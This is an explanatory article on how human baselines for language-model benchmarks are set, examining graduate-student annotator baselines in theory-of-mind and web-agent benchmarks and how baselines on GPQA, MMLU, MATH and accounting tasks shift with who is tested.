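# Human baselines for language-model benchmarks: how they are set, what graduate-student annotators add or distort, and what a gap to frontier models means

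## What is a human baseline, and how is one measured?

A human baseline is the score that a specified group of people gets on a benchmark under specified conditions. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. A model's score is hard to interpret on its own because 70% may be excellent on one test and poor on another. Researchers therefore often give the same tasks to people and report the two scores together. The human-model gap is the human baseline minus the model's score, so it is negative when the model scores higher than the people did.

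An invented question shows the parts:

> Priya puts the last slice of cake in the fridge and leaves for work. While she is out, her flatmate Tom moves it to the oven. Priya comes home and wants the cake. Where will she look first? (A) In the fridge. (B) In the oven. (C) In Tom's room. (D) In the bin.

The answer key, or gold labels, lists the answers the benchmark counts as correct. For this question, the key is A. Suppose a benchmark has 100 such questions. Random guessing would score about 25%. If a model matches the key on 83 questions and a group of people averages 91%, the human baseline is 91% and the gap is 8 points.

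The people who answer benchmark questions are called annotators. Some supply the answers that become the key, while others take the finished test to provide the human baseline. Many are crowdworkers, who do individual paid tasks through online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific.

Reading-comprehension tests made human baselines familiar. For SQuAD, a 2016 set of questions about Wikipedia articles, researchers collected at least three crowdworker answers per question and scored one, as the human attempt, against the others. Public leaderboards then ranked the human score alongside models, which later surpassed it. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) found that the human score ranked 30th on SQuAD's second version and, on two collections of language-understanding tasks, 23rd (GLUE) and 8th (SuperGLUE).

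### The Sally-Anne test

The cake question copies a children's test of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. Psychologists often test this ability with a false-belief task, a story in which a character is wrong about something, usually where an object is.

In the Sally-Anne test, a researcher acts out a scene with two dolls. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Anne moves the marble to her own box. Sally comes back, and the researcher asks the child where Sally will look. The right answer is the basket. A child who points to the box has given the marble's real location, which Sally does not know. *What Do You Have in Mind?*, a review of such measures, also describes a control question about where the object really is. A child who misses the control question has probably lost the thread of the story, so the researcher can learn little about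 theory of mind from that child's wrong answer about Sally. When the psychologists Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith ran the test in 1985, 23 of 27 children without a diagnosis passed, compared with 4 of 20 autistic children.

The story and its solution appear in many texts, so a language model may answer correctly from recall. This is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A human baseline cannot settle the question, because even if every person in the sample scored 100%, the model might still be recalling the answer.

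### From recruits to a score

A baseline study starts with a choice of participants, which varies widely between studies. *AwarenessBench* (2026) reports three groups of twelve: high-school students, PhD students and IT engineers. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) used 407 members of the public with a wide range of jobs. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal, recommends a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Few studies come close to this. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI researchers tend to use whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or crowdworkers. The choice can change the baseline considerably. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of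 whether "they" refers to one person or several, crowdworkers scored about 69% and local student annotators 80.8%.

People are slow and expensive to test, so they usually answer only a sample of a benchmark's questions. *RAIL* (2026), a benchmark of listening and audio reasoning, has about 6,000 items across 32 abilities. For its human baseline, *RAIL* drew 20 items at random from each ability, 640 in all, and gave 100 of them to each of 24 people, so that every item received between two and five answers. It then rescored the models on the same 640 items. Otherwise, part of any gap between people and models might have come from one side getting easier questions.

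The instructions have to give people the same task as the model. In *HUME*, El Assadi, Chung and colleagues (2025) measured people on tasks such as sorting texts by topic and rating how similar two sentences are. They kept the original datasets' labels and rating scales, and first tested the wording of their instructions on a small subset to find ambiguities. Burnell and colleagues want people and models to have the same instructions, worked examples (if any), answer format and tools.

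Time, tools and pay are part of elicitation, the effort to draw out the best performance from a model or a person. Participants in *AwarenessBench* had up to five hours and could use calculators and electronic dictionaries, but not search engines or chatbots. Those who passed the quality screens received $70. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), Prolific participants earned £15 an hour and could use the web and AI tools, provided they did not rely on AI alone. Both studies report a "human" score, although the first measured people working mostly unaided and the second allowed help from a chatbot. Chollet and colleagues paid $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task solved, which gave participants a reason to keep trying.

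While collecting answers, researchers hide the answer key from participants and screen for inattention, usually with an attention check, a trivial question that anyone who reads it will get right. The complementarity study excluded four of its 424 participants this way. The baseline also depends on what counts as an attempt. Chollet and colleagues included any task that stayed on a participant's screen for more than five seconds, so someone who looked at a puzzle for ten seconds and moved on was recorded as failing it.

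Then the researchers have to turn many people's answers into one number. Suppose five people answer five questions like the one about the cake, and each gets exactly one wrong, a different one each time. Each person scores 80%, so the average is also 80%. A majority vote, which scores only the answer that most people chose, gives 100% because four of the five were right on every question.

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) uses a more unusual baseline. Its 517 Prolific participants together made 20 attempts at each problem, and the "human" score is the 80th percentile on each problem. The paper's reason is that poor answers often reflected low effort rather than low ability. That is plausible, but the baseline is then a composite of high scores on every problem, and perhaps no single participant did well on all of them.

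Researchers also report inter-annotator agreement, which is how often independent annotators give the same answer. Because annotators sometimes agree by chance, researchers often correct the figure with Cohen's kappa (for two annotators) or Fleiss's kappa (for more). Kappa is (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*), where *p* is the observed rate of agreement and *e* is the rate expected by chance. Two annotators who agree on 80% of questions, and would agree on 25% by chance, have a kappa of 0.73. A low kappa can mean that the annotators were careless or that the questions lack a clear answer.

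The last step is scoring, ideally under the same rule for humans and models. In *StateSight* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning from images, human answers had to match the key exactly, as the models' did, and a blank counted as wrong.

A score from a sample also needs a confidence interval, the range of true scores compatible with the measured one given the number of questions or people in the sample. If someone answers a share *s* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), and the usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way. Someone who gets 91 of 100 questions right has an interval of roughly 85% to 97%, so a model at 83% falls below it. With 18 right out of 20, the margin grows to about 13 points either way, and the same model is no longer clearly behind.

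### Four reference points

"Human performance" can mean the score of the average person, a trained professional or the best person available, or the highest score the answer key allows. These scores can differ widely on the same test.

An "average person" baseline is the mean score of a sample of people. In the original ARC puzzles, the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. *H-ARC* (2024) puts average human performance on the evaluation set at 64.2%, with three attempts per puzzle. The average also depends on how the results are grouped. For the successor test, ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues report that people succeeded on 66% of all attempts, but on 75% when the results are grouped by task.

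A trained professional has relevant education or experience, but the term "expert" is used broadly. In *AstroAlertBench* (2026), five experts each classified the same 15 astronomical alerts. They were right in 30.67% of the 75 trials, with abstentions counted as errors, and the best expert got seven of the 15 right (46.67%). Several models, including GPT-5.4, scored near 40%, above the experts' average but below the best expert. That ordering is weak evidence because 40% of 15 alerts is six, only one fewer than the best expert got right.

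The word "available" matters in that phrase. The best human performance in *MANBench* (2025), a test of reasoning over images and text, came from a 21-year-old student with a background in algorithm competitions, and the paper notes that this is not the highest level of expertise in the world. IBM's Deep Blue, by contrast, played chess against Garry Kasparov, who was at the top of the field.

The maximum score is nominally 100%, but reaching it requires agreeing with the answer key on every question. If the key for the cake question says "oven" by mistake, everyone who understands the story loses a point. With five such errors in 100 questions, perfect understanding earns 95%, and only a system that reproduces the errors can score higher. El Assadi and colleagues similarly point out that the maximum score on embedding benchmarks assumes perfect consensus about the answers, and they warn against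 treating the human score as an upper bound.

Pooled scores cause the most confusion, because readers can mistake them for the best individual's score when no individual achieved them. Each task in ARC-AGI-2 was solved by at least two people, which could be summarized as a human score of 100%. But participants attempted only about 26 test items per session, so no one took the whole test, and the 100% results from the designers dropping candidate tasks that fewer than two people could solve. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on this benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. That is well above the average tester's score but below the pooled one, so whether the model outperforms people depends on which baseline is used.

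### What baselines are for

How good a baseline has to be depends on what it is for. The most modest use is to show how hard a test is. *Soohak* (2026), a mathematics benchmark that runs from olympiad problems to research questions, recruited five teams, from olympiad medallists to published researchers, to see which kinds of expertise help with the problems. The paper advises care in comparing the teams' scores with the models', because people have a time limit, models have a limit on how much text they may generate, and there is no way to convert one limit into the other.

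A baseline can also show that the questions can be answered. *StateSight* used thirty adults to test whether the benchmark is interpretable, and states that they do not estimate the ability of the population. A handful of people can be enough for this. *ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) bases its grid puzzles on analogies with real-world objects and phenomena, including one that encodes Kepler's law that a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. One participant in six solved that puzzle, which shows that it is solvable, though its designers call it a little far-fetched.

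Some designers build the baseline into the score. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of small games without instructions, ten members of the public try each game, and the designers consider including it only if at least two of those people finish it. For each level, they rank the people who completed it by number of moves and use the upper-median player as the baseline. If that player needed *h* moves and the model needed *a*, the model earns (*h*/*a*)² for the level, up to a cap. For example, a model that takes 100 moves when the baseline player took 10 earns 1%. The 62.7% in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, therefore reflects both what the model completed and how many moves it needed compared with people who had succeeded, so it is not the share of games the model finished.

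Claims of "human-level" performance require a baseline that includes the spread of human scores as well as the average. They usually concern a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models at the time. Burnell and colleagues propose reporting the percentage of people whom a system outperforms on each of ten mental faculties. A system that beats the median on all ten would match at least half the sample, while one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in it. On *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a benchmark in which people and models solve cases, for example, GPT-4.1 performed at the human average and GPT-5 at the level of the top 5%. Such a placement holds only for the benchmark and sample used, as Romero and colleagues stress.

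AI companies test whether their models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and they cite the results when they judge a model's risk. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting these tests. Where there is a human baseline, they want the company to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how it recruited and motivated them, and how much time and which resources they had. They want these details because rushed or poorly motivated experts produce a low baseline, which makes a model that beats it look more dangerous than it is. A baseline set only by a few outstanding specialists can cause the opposite error, because a model can fall short of them and still know enough to help a novice do harm.

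## How have graduate students been used as the human baseline?

The human score on many benchmarks comes from a small group of graduate students. Three of the four benchmarks described here test theory of mind, and their baselines come from three, eleven and twenty students. The fourth, included for comparison, tests whether a model can operate websites and has a baseline from five students. All four papers appeared between 2023 and 2025, and their model scores are for OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which much stronger systems have since replaced.

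### Persuasion dialogues

*PersuasiveToM* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can follow what two people are thinking while one tries to persuade the other. In the running example, Bob wants Alice to join a botanical garden tour, and Alice would rather go shopping. Multiple-choice questions after each exchange ask what each character wants (desire), how each thinks the other feels about the plan (belief), and what each is trying to do with a particular remark (intention). Other questions ask which strategy the persuader will use next (prediction) and whether a given strategy is effective (judgement). The benchmark has 525 dialogues, 15 from each of 35 areas of life, and nearly 19,000 questions.

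For the human score, the team recruited three computer science graduate students and gave them the same prompts as the models. It took the majority answer to each question, or picked one at random when all three differed. The paper does not mention pay, and it describes the workload as "50 dialogues in total", about a tenth of the benchmark.

A total of 50 dialogues is hard to reconcile with the results. Yu and colleagues also report how often the students correctly answered every question of a given type about the persuadee in a dialogue, which was 61.11% for desire, 55.56% for belief and 81.82% for intention. With 50 dialogues, each dialogue would count for two percentage points, so none of these figures could occur. But 11 out of 18 is 61.11%, and 10 out of 18 is 55.56%. Several of the students' scores in the table below also match a whole number of correct answers out of 91, which is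 how many questions 18 or 19 dialogues of average length would contain. The "total" may combine three separate workloads of about 17 dialogues each, in which case the human baseline rests on about a third as much material as a reader would assume.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The GPT-4o results are for the August 2024 version, first answering directly and then instructed to think step by step.

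| Question type | Guessing | Students | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuader's desire | 50.00 | 100.00 | 98.75 | 96.51 |
| Persuader's belief | 25.00 | 92.31 | 89.49 | 83.57 |
| Persuader's intention | 16.67 | 78.02 | 46.02 | 46.10 |
| Persuadee's desire | 33.33 | 84.62 | 50.10 | 68.72 |
| Persuadee's belief | 25.00 | 87.91 | 80.03 | 83.56 |
| Persuadee's intention | 25.00 | 94.50 | 88.78 | 87.54 |
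| Next strategy | 25.00 | 86.81 | 73.00 | 77.06 |
| Judgement of strategy | 50.00 | 97.83 | 97.55 | 95.88 |

The students lead on every question type, but on three of them by less than three points. The largest gaps are on the persuader's intention (32 points) and the persuadee's desire (about 35 points when GPT-4o answers directly). Thinking step by step cuts the desire gap to 16 points. When answering desire questions directly, GPT-4o scored below all seven smaller models in the study, including InternLM-2.5-7B at 71.45%, although it beat InternLM on the other seven question types. A general weakness in social understanding would not produce that pattern.

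The answer key may partly explain the gaps. The dialogues come from DailyPersuasion, a 2024 dataset that Yu and colleagues list among those synthesised with language models. The dataset already contained enough information, such as the tone of each remark and the persuader's strategy at each turn, to settle most of the answers. Only the questions about the persuader's intention and the persuadee's desire needed new labels, and these two question types show the largest gaps.

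Three graduate students labelled 25 dialogues for these questions. The team then wrote a prompt with worked examples to align DeepSeek-V3's answers with the students' labels, and used the model to label the rest. As a check, the team measured agreement on a sample of 100 dialogues. Fleiss's kappa was 0.76 for the persuadee's desire and 0.78 for the persuader's intention, according to the text (a table attaches the two figures to the opposite characters). Those are good values, but the paper does not identify the raters or state whether the three students who labelled the 25 dialogues were the three who later took the test. If they were, the human score on these two question types partly reflects the students' agreement with their own labels. Even if they were different people, the labels follow a pattern set by students with a similar background.

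The intention questions leave much to interpretation. Their six options come from the psychologist Robert Cialdini's principles of persuasion, such as scarcity, authority and reciprocity. In one example, Bob recommends a holiday in Bali with white-water rafting, volcanoes and hidden waterfalls. According to the answer key, Bob wants the experience to seem unique or scarce. GPT-4o answered that Bob wants to make the other person feel accepted through "concessions, promises, or benefits". The paper presents this as a typical model error, but the attractions could reasonably be read as benefits.

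The strategy questions have a different limitation, which is that a solver has to guess how a particular script continues. The "correct" next strategy is the one the persuader uses next in the dialogue, and the wrong options are strategies from other turns of the same conversation. Another strategy might work better on a real person in Alice's position, but the benchmark would still mark it wrong. The judgement questions do not test real effectiveness either. In the botanical garden example, Bob brings up the garden's history and the label for Alice's desire slips from neutral to "not likely to join", yet the answer key counts that strategy as effective. The persuadee in this dataset always ends up agreeing to the proposal or at least considering it, so no dialogue shows persuasion failing outright.

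### Conversations that someone missed

*FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) tests reasoning about false beliefs through small talk among several people. In one conversation, Kailey steps out for coffee, and while she is away Linda tells the others about her golden retriever. Kailey returns without knowing the dog's breed. Test-takers must say what breed Kailey would think the dog is, once by choosing between two answers and once in free text. They must also list everyone who could say what breed the dog is and, separately, everyone who knows that it is a golden retriever. They then answer both list questions again in yes-or-no form for each character. All the answers depend on who heard what, so anyone who has followed the conversation should get them all right. The benchmark has 256 conversations and about 10,000 questions.

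Language models did most of the writing here too. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, wrote the conversations. GPT-4 identified what the absent character had missed and wrote factual questions about it. It then answered each question twice, once using the part of the conversation the character missed and once using the part they heard. The second became the correct answer for what the character believed. Three crowdworkers checked each conversation for coherence and safety, and workers also verified the answers to the two-option belief questions. The team removed the roughly 8.6% of question sets that workers marked as wrong.

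For the human baseline, eleven student volunteers from computer science answered 32 question sets, with no tutorial or examples beyond the instructions that the models received. Only one student answered each set, so errors could not be corrected by majority vote, and a single mistake lowered the score by about three points. The students chose the right belief in 30 of the 32 sets (93.8%) and answered each of the two list questions correctly in 29 (90.6%). They answered every question correctly in 28 sets, which is the 87.5% that the paper reports as the human score on all questions.

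GPT-4, tested in June 2023 on the shorter version of each conversation, scored 12.3% by that measure, or 26.6% when it reasoned step by step. When Kim and colleagues repeated the test in October, the step-by-step score was 14.8%. These gaps of 60 points or more between the students and GPT-4 are larger than they should be, because GPT-4 had to answer more questions. The students answered three questions per set and skipped the yes-or-no questions, which the team considered redundant for people who had already made the lists. To earn credit for a set, a model also had to answer those questions correctly for every character.

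Comparing scores on single question types is fairer. In June 2023, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning scored 80.6% on the two-option belief questions, 13 points below the students. On the list questions it scored 51.1% and 63.6%, while the students scored 90.6%. GPT-4 was clearly behind the students, but the gap was smaller than in the headline numbers.

Scoring whole sets of questions is still useful, because a model can match people on one type of question and do much worse on the full set. The team also trained a small model, Flan-T5-XL, on some of the conversations and tested it on new topics. It matched the students on the two-option belief questions, at 93.4%, but scored only 53.7% on whole sets.

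### A test written from scratch

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) wrote all 2,860 multiple-choice questions in *ToMBench* themselves, because models may have seen the published psychological tests during training. The questions cover eight kinds of task from psychology, including false beliefs, hints and faux pas. In one story, Mike wins a piano competition and his brother praises him. The first question asks what Mike probably feels, and the answer is pride. The second says he feels guilty instead and asks why. The answer is that his brother works very hard, with no free time, to pay for the lessons.

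The researchers, trained in theory of mind by psychologists, wrote both the questions and the answer key. A second member of the team answered each question. The two then discussed and revised any item they disagreed on, and a third member settled any remaining disagreements. Agreement reached 99.4%, but this figure reflects the consensus after discussion. A newcomer might agree with the key much less often, as the student baseline suggests. On stories about persuasion, the team's final agreement was 95%, while the students matched the key on 70% of questions. On questions about what words like "almost" and "some" imply, the figures were 100% and 75.5%.

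Twenty graduate students, all native speakers of Chinese, completed the Chinese version between them and were paid $15 each. The paper does not explain how they divided the questions. If each question went to one student, they answered an average of 143 questions each, at about ten cents a question. They received no tutorial or examples. They averaged 85.4% over the eight tasks, compared with 75.3% for the best model, the November 2023 version of GPT-4.

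GPT-4 beat the students on one of the eight tasks, the false-belief stories, where the students scored 86.8%. The paper attributes GPT-4's lead to the many published examples of such stories and their rigid template. When a story counted only if every question about it was answered correctly, the students' overall score fell by 13.6 points and GPT-4's fell further, widening the overall gap from 10.1 points to 16.2.

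Chen and colleagues also used the Chinese score as the human baseline for the English version, which GPT-4 translated and the team checked by hand. They justify this with a 2018 study that found no significant effect of language or culture on how native English and Chinese speakers performed on theory-of-mind tasks. That study compared speakers, so it is not evidence that each of the 2,860 questions was equally hard in both versions, and no English-speaking participant took the test. The models' scores differed significantly between the two versions. This could be because the models handle one language better than the other or because translation changed the questions, and an English human baseline would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

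### Tasks on websites

For *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-sharing site and the back office of a web shop. A model has to carry out requests on them, such as finding out when the user last bought shampoo or posting a question in the right forum. The team produced the 812 tasks by filling in 241 templates. If a request calls for an answer, the benchmark compares the reply with a reference answer. Otherwise, a program inspects the site to see whether the change has happened. Two annotators worked out each reference answer, and a third settled any disagreements.

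The baseline came from five computer science graduate students, who attempted one task from each of 170 templates. They completed 133 of the 170 tasks (78.24%) and took 110 seconds per task on average. They did somewhat worse on tasks that required finding information (74.68%) than on other tasks (81.32%). GPT-4's best result in 2023 was 14.41%, with a prompt that omitted an instruction in the students' guidelines to stop if the task seemed impossible. With that instruction, GPT-4 gave up on more than half of the feasible tasks and scored 11.70%. The difference between the two prompts is small compared with the gap of more than 60 points between GPT-4 and the students.

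In half of their failures, the students misread the request, gave only part of the answer or left the task unfinished. One gave a travel distance when asked for a travel time, and another gave a name without the email address. The same five students would probably have scored higher with more care or a second look, so 78% is not an upper limit on human performance.

*WebATLAS* (2025), which presents an agent for such websites, cites the students' 78% score as a sign that many of the tasks "cannot be performed". The benchmark deliberately includes some impossible requests, but the correct response to those is to say that they are impossible, and the students got all of them right. They may have lost some points on other tasks because of errors in the answer key. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes a later release, WebArena-Verified, with audited tasks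 and reference answers. Models have since scored well above GPT-4. A tracker, Steel.dev's *WebArena*, lists Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 in eighth place at 58.9%.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that people from other backgrounds might score differently. They write that an average user may not know what a merge request is (a proposal to add one's changes to a shared body of code). The team also chose the kinds of website by reviewing about 200 examples from their own browsing histories. The baseline therefore comes from people who resemble the designers, working on the sorts of site the designers use. That is sensible for code-sharing tasks, because the score of someone who had never used such a site would mostly reflect unfamiliarity with it. It is less clear how a computer-science degree helps someone judge whether Alice wants to go shopping.

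### Why researchers choose students

The most obvious reason for using graduate students is that they are close at hand, since benchmark designers often work at universities. Chen and colleagues write that they chose graduate students because of the "objective conditions available to us", and that they accepted participants in the order they signed up.

Using students is also cheap. The *ToMBench* baseline cost $300 in payments, and the *FANToM* students were volunteers. By comparison, session fees for the ARC-AGI-2 baseline came to at least $46,000. A team can get a human baseline from students in a few days without applying for funding.

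Researchers can also train and supervise students more closely than anonymous crowdworkers. *DiscoSense* (2022), a test of commonsense reasoning built around connecting words, needed people to check whether its answers could be identified. Its designers shortlisted undergraduate and graduate students who were native English speakers and had relevant background knowledge. They trained the students for an hour, ranked them by a test and hired the best at $10 an hour. During the work, they held video meetings to correct misunderstandings and replaced students whose work was poor with the next on the list. This is a careful way to find out whether a question has a recoverable answer, but it would overestimate ordinary human performance because the students were selected by a test and coached.

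Finally, graduate students are familiar with long written instructions and multiple-choice tests, which matters when the designers want people and models to start from the same information. The *PersuasiveToM* students worked from the same prompts as the models, and the *FANToM* and *ToMBench* students had no tutorial. People with less practice at such tests might have needed more explanation, which would have made the comparison less equal.

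These are good reasons if the aim is to show that people can find the answers to a benchmark's questions. They are weaker support for claims about people in general, which the papers tend to base on these scores. *ToMBench*, for instance, concludes that language models lack a human-level theory of mind because they score ten points below 20 Chinese graduate students.

### What the papers leave out

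The four papers differ in how much they report about the students who set their baselines:

| Benchmark | Field of study | Pay | First language | How students were found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersuasiveToM | Computer science | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| FANToM | Computer science | Volunteers | Not stated | Not stated |
| ToMBench | Not stated | $15 each | Chinese | In order of registration |
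| WebArena | Computer science | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

None of the four descriptions gives the students' ages or individual scores. The missing scores matter more, because one careless or unusually able participant can shift the result in a group of three or five, and readers can't tell whether that happened. Three of the four papers omit the students' first language, which matters for tests that depend on tone and implication. The descriptions also leave out whether the students knew the researchers. A student from the same laboratory might already have heard how the questions work, or might try harder for a colleague than a stranger would for a small fee.

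Such omissions are common in natural language processing research. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers from 2018 to 2025. Papers reported how they recruited annotators for 90.4% of the tasks and what expertise the annotators had for 86.5%, but they gave language proficiency for only 24.0% and training for 18.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted this information and matched a set of carefully checked human labels about 80% of the time, so the percentages are approximate. Most of the tasks involved labelling data or rating model output, and human baselines were too rare for the team to chart their reporting separately.

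In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies in which people judge longer texts written by models, reading 284 of the papers in full. Only about half of these included the guidelines the judges used, even though the team gave credit for any information on a point, however thin.

Some papers describe their annotators better, which takes little space. *IDRBench* (2025), a test of whether models can handle research that crosses disciplines, used nine students to label its data. It reports their pay, about $18 an hour, and includes a small table of their fields and levels of study, which range from the fourth year of an undergraduate degree to the second year of a PhD. Kunilovskaya and colleagues compared six models with a human score from twelve people, eight of whom were master's or PhD students. They report the annotators' gender, countries of origin,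 command of English and approximate hours of work.

Under the reporting standard from McCaslin and colleagues, a paper would also report any feature of the recruitment that probably biased the sample, and any important difference between the test people took and the one the model took. To meet the second requirement, *FANToM* would have had to report the missing yes-or-no questions alongside the 87.5%.

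## How much does the baseline depend on who is tested?

Some benchmarks have scores for more than one group of people, and those scores can differ by 30 to 55 points. A model can therefore score well above one human baseline and well below another on the same test.

### The same test with different people

Three benchmarks show how widely human baselines can range. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, which has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. David Rein and colleagues released GPQA in 2023, with 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written to be hard to answer with a web search. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, which has 12,500 problems from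 high-school competitions. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU and GPQA and almost nothing on MATH.

| Test | People | Number tested | Time and help | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Crowdworkers | Not stated | Not stated | 34.5% |
| MMLU | Experts (estimate) | None | Varies by exam | 89.8% |
| GPQA | Scientists outside their field | Three per question | Over 30 minutes per question on average, with web access | 34% |
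| GPQA | Scientists in their field | Two per question | From 5 to 190 minutes per question, by their own account | 65% |
| MATH | A computer science PhD student | One | One hour for 20 problems, by hand | 40% |
| MATH | A three-time olympiad gold medallist | One | One hour for 20 problems, by hand | 90% |

The largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU in 2020, nine points above the crowdworkers and 46 points below the experts, but neither human figure is reliable. The crowdworkers' score is what people would get if they knew about 13% of the answers and guessed the rest. Without the number of workers, their pay or the time they had, a reader can't tell how much of the low score was due to haste rather than ignorance.

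MMLU's expert baseline of 89.8% is an estimate, because no experts took the test. Where exam records existed, Hendrycks and colleagues used the accuracy of test-takers at the 95th percentile, which is about 87% for the US medical licensing exam. Where there were no records, they made an educated guess. The baseline therefore represents an imaginary person who is close to the top in medicine, law and every other subject. OpenAI's o1 scored 90.8% in 2024, but a one-point lead doesn't mean much when part of the baseline is guesswork.

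GPQA gives a better comparison because both groups answered the questions. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes the experts as people who held or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field, so some were graduate students. The "non-experts" held PhDs in other sciences, according to *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents. A chemist could be an expert on one question and a non-expert on the next. The 31-point difference between the groups therefore has little to do with general ability or years of education, and "PhD-level" means little unless the field is named. GPT-4 scored 39% at the time, which was higher than scientists scored outside their fields but much lower than they scored within them.

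### How GPQA's human score changed

AI companies usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. A question qualified only if both experts who checked it answered correctly and most of the non-experts did not. The original experts therefore score 100% on Diamond by definition, so their answers can't provide a baseline for it. *USA* gives 65% and 34% as the human scores on Diamond, but these figures are for the wider set.

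OpenAI recruited a new group of experts with PhDs for *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), its announcement of o1. They scored just under 70% on Diamond, according to a news report reposted by Human Progress as *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*, while o1 scored 78%. A later paper, *FrontierScience*, cites Rein and colleagues for an expert baseline of 70%, but the abstract by Rein and colleagues gives 65%, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that the experts recognised in retrospect. The 70% looks like the score of OpenAI's recruits, who were different people answering a different selection of questions.

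The average also hides differences between subjects. On single attempts, o1 answered 92.8% of physics questions correctly, 69.2% of biology questions and 64.7% of chemistry questions. In the announcement, OpenAI did not give human scores by subject or say whether each expert answered questions only in their own field. If the experts were about equally good in all three subjects, o1 beat the physicists easily, roughly tied with the biologists and lost to the chemists. OpenAI cautioned that the result doesn't make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects. These subject differences matter less in practice now that GPT-5.2 has scored 92%, but they mattered for OpenAI's 2024 claim.

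Papers can avoid such ambiguity by breaking down expert scores by specialism, and the reporting standard from McCaslin and colleagues includes sample wording for this. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the results of experiments, gave each person in its baseline questions from their own area. About three quarters of them had doctorates, and the reported percentages are consistent with a group of 39. None of them were among the experts who built the benchmark, so nobody was tested on questions they had helped to write.

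### When more expertise lowers the score

Scores varied widely among the six university students who attempted the same 20 problems for the MATH baseline. A computer science PhD student who did not especially like mathematics got eight right. The others got 13, 14, 15, 18 and 18, and one of the two who got 18 was a gold medallist. The average is 72%, but a team could also have truthfully reported university-student performance as 40% by testing only the PhD student, or as 90% by testing only the gold medallist.

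Enthusiasm for mathematics predicted scores well in this small group. The two students who said they liked it beat the one who was ambivalent, and the two with strong competition records did best. The gold medallist made only arithmetic slips, which a calculator might have prevented. Hendrycks and colleagues call the comparison "rough but informative", which is about right given that they tested one person at each level of skill.

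More qualified people do not always score higher. In *Soohak*, five teams of five had a nominal four and a half hours for 79 problems and could use any tools except AI. Undergraduate mathematicians with olympiad experience did better than a team of researchers with PhDs. The paper attributes this to the format, which suits people trained to find short solutions quickly. A team that split the problems evenly had about 17 minutes of one person's time for each. The problems also covered so many areas that deep knowledge of one was of limited use.

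Using only the PhD team as the baseline would have made models look stronger relative to "expert mathematicians" than relative to good undergraduates. Gemini-3-Pro scored 60.8% on these problems, compared with 50.6% for the five teams combined, counting a problem as solved if any team solved it. This is evidence that the model is better than these teams at answering many varied problems under a time limit. Research mathematicians rarely work that way, and a test lasting several weeks might have ranked the teams differently.

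### Accountants, AI researchers and language specialists

Recent studies have compared models with very different groups of people. Mercor, a company that hires professionals to create benchmarks and other work for AI developers, chose accountants. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026), 12 "junior accountants" worked through four scenarios in which a company closes its books at the end of the month. They had to find the right numbers in the company's files, do the calculations and deliver a table of results. Their scores ranged from zero to about 90% and averaged about 37%. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts. It took less than ten minutes each time, while most of the accountants' attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours.

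The 12 "junior" accountants could reasonably count as mid-level, since all were certified public accountants and they averaged about five and a half years' experience. Before the study, the people who wrote the tasks expected juniors to average 30% and mid-level accountants 55%. The participants scored slightly above the estimate for juniors and 18 points below the one for mid-level accountants.

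The tasks also favoured the models. They were simplified versions of tasks from Mercor's own benchmark, whose designers had added hard-to-spot requirements to make models fail. Overlooking one number could make several later answers wrong. The accountants worked without the colleagues and knowledge of the company that they would normally have. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* lists a top score of 71.5% on the full benchmark, so the near-perfect scores apply only to the simplified version. Mercor (2026) also states that the benchmark leaves out tax and audit, which are a large part of many certified accountants' work.

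The company was studying its own product, so an independent replication would be useful. Still, the difference of about 60 points is much too large to come from the choice of label, and even the best accountant did worse than the model. The result is good evidence that recent models are better than working accountants at finding and combining numbers in unfamiliar files. Barton says explicitly that it does not show that accountants are replaceable, because the study did not test client communication or knowing which questions to ask.

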